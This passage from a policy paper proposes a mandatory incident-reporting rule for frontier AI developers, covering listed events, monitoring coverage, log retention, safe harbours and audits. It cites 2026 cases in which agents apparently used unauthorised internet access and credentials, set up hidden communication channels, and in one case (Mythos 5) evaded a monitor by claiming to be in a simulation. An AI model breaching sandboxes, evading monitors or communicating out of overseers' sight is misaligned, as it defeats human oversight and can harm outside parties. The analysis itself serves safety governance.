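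A voluntary channel can pass on only what a company has noticed and understood, and companies that underinvest in monitoring will notice less. Better rules for sharing would not remove this limit, as the events of 2026 show. The Forum published its paper on 12 May, the same day that an agent at OpenAI posted the first note on the message board. OpenAI's incident response leaders still did not know about the board in July, so they could hardly have told other companies about it. Anthropic, also a Forum member, began searching its own logs only after OpenAI's public disclosure.

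Defining what must be reported is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, that law still had no settled definition of what a company had to report. A duty to report any "significant" near miss could have the same problem.

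Concrete events are easier to define than degrees of danger. Engineers can usually agree on whether an agent used a password that nobody gave it, even if they disagree about how much this increased the risk of a catastrophe. A regulator with limited power to update the list could add new behaviours and remove those it already understands. Waiting for perfect terms is also risky. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that acting early can entrench ineffective policies, but delay can leave society exposed to serious risks. A duty to report is one of the less risky ways to act early, because it produces evidence that lawmakers can use to correct the duty.

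Hoefer notes that the fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit applies to these reports too. GovAI and IAPS propose safe harbours in response. Relying on voluntary reports does not solve the problem, because Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet.

However, if a safe harbour protected companies that report near misses from paying for later accidents, it could reduce their reason to prevent them. The protection should therefore only stop the report from being used as evidence, and leave victims free to prove their case from other records.

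Companies also need to believe that the protection will last, because a developer deciding whether to write down something embarrassing will think about lawsuits several years away. American firms that share information about cyber threats have had some protection from liability, but at the start of November 2026 only a stopgap measure was keeping it in force until 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the protection through 2035.

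Critics could also cite California's disengagement reports as a sign that a legal duty would produce more useless figures, which is likely if the law asks only for a count. A developer could lower its count by monitoring less. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. They propose minimum requirements for both the assessment and the report.

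The Forum's warnings about deadlines and capacity are more convincing. A company that must explain an event within days may send an unreliable explanation, so an early notice should cover only what staff saw and what they have done, with the analysis to follow. An agency without enough skilled people to read the reports will prevent few accidents. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use, although federal agencies are often better placed to act on it.

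### A sample rule

The rule below shows one way to combine these proposals. It would apply to companies already covered by California's law, and it would extend to their unreleased models and any tests that contractors run for them. Lawmakers could also use its six elements as a checklist for federal bills such as SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER.

| Element | Cause of underinvestment it addresses | What it leaves alone |
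|---|---|---|
| Listed events | Staff see a harmless outcome as a success, or cannot tell what counts | Dangers that nobody has thought to list |
| Run counts | Managers and investors cannot compare developers, so careful work earns no credit | Differences in how hard or risky the tasks are |
| Minimum coverage | Much of the harm falls on outsiders, and rivals gain from spending less | Weak monitors, and too few people to read the alerts |
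| Data retention | Keeping no records looks cheaper | Logs that nobody reads |
| Protected recipient | Companies fear that reports will become evidence against them | The share of harm that developers bear |
| Audits | Nobody notices or rewards prevention | Pressure to launch, if the fine is smaller than the gain |

**Listed events.** A developer would record every time an agent breaches or tries to breach a network or sandbox boundary, uses a communication channel or credentials that nobody gave it, or alters or evades monitoring. It would also record any safeguard that staff find switched off or misconfigured, since the open connection in Anthropic's outside tests existed before a model used it. If at most one safeguard remained between the agent and harm to outsiders, the developer would send a short notice within 72 hours. Everything else would go into a quarterly table. An open category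 for events that surprised staff would catch some of what the list omits.

The developer would report the number of runs separately for training, evaluation and internal use, and for agents with and without internet access, so that officials could compare rates instead of totals.

**Minimum coverage.** A minimum-coverage rule would require developers to automatically monitor every run in which an agent uses tools, which is already OpenAI's stated goal. They would also have to plant test cases and publish the share that their monitors catch. Without the rule, a developer can appear safer by monitoring less. Suppose two developers each complete the same number of runs. One monitors all of them and reports 60 events, while the other monitors a tenth and reports 20. If the monitored tenth is typical, the second developer had about 200 events but reported a third as many as the first. A fixed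 minimum works even if a developer bears little of the harm from an accident, because it must pay for the monitoring regardless. But regulators would have to revise the minimum as monitors improve, or companies could meet it with obsolete ones.

**Data retention.** US defence contracting offers a precedent. According to DC3, the defence department's cyber crime centre, contractors must report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve the affected data for 90 days so that the department can request it. For AI logs, 90 days is too short if the period starts when the agent acts. OpenAI's agents left their first known file on the package service on 20 April, exactly 90 days before the alert of 19 July, and Anthropic needed about seven months to find its January incident. Keeping logs for a year would have covered both cases. Storing so much data costs money and raises privacy concerns,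 so the rule could exempt ordinary customer conversations in which the model used no tools.

Developers would report precursor events to an office that cannot fine anyone, as pilots report safety problems to NASA. Anonymity would protect a company much less than it protects a pilot, because so few developers would be reporting that an official could often guess which one had sent a report. Protection would therefore have to come mainly from limits on how regulators and plaintiffs may use the reports. These limits would not apply if the developer had concealed the event, or had known of the weakness and failed to fix it by an agreed date. The office could still remove the names of individual employees, who may fear their managers more than the regulator.

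**Audits.** An auditor would look for listed events independently and check whether the developer had reported them. It would also check whether staff had completed the repairs they promised. If a developer leaves out 30% of its events and the auditor finds ten at random, the chance that all ten appear in the reports is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so even a small audit would probably expose the omissions. The same audit would have only a 40% chance of catching a developer that leaves out 5%, but that developer is doing fairly well. Finding ten events among millions of runs would be the expensive part, and the auditor would need its own monitor, since the developer's would miss the same events again.

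Under this rule, once OpenAI's staff saw the forbidden internet access around 26 May, the company would have had until about 29 May to report it, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Officials could then have asked which other teams knew and when the company would close the route. The rule would have helped less with Mythos 5, because a monitor that accepts a model's claim to be in a simulation records no event to report. It also would not have given the government the power to stop OpenAI's run on 27 June. The on-call staff would still have made that decision, so a developer needs its own rule for pausing even if the law requires it to report.
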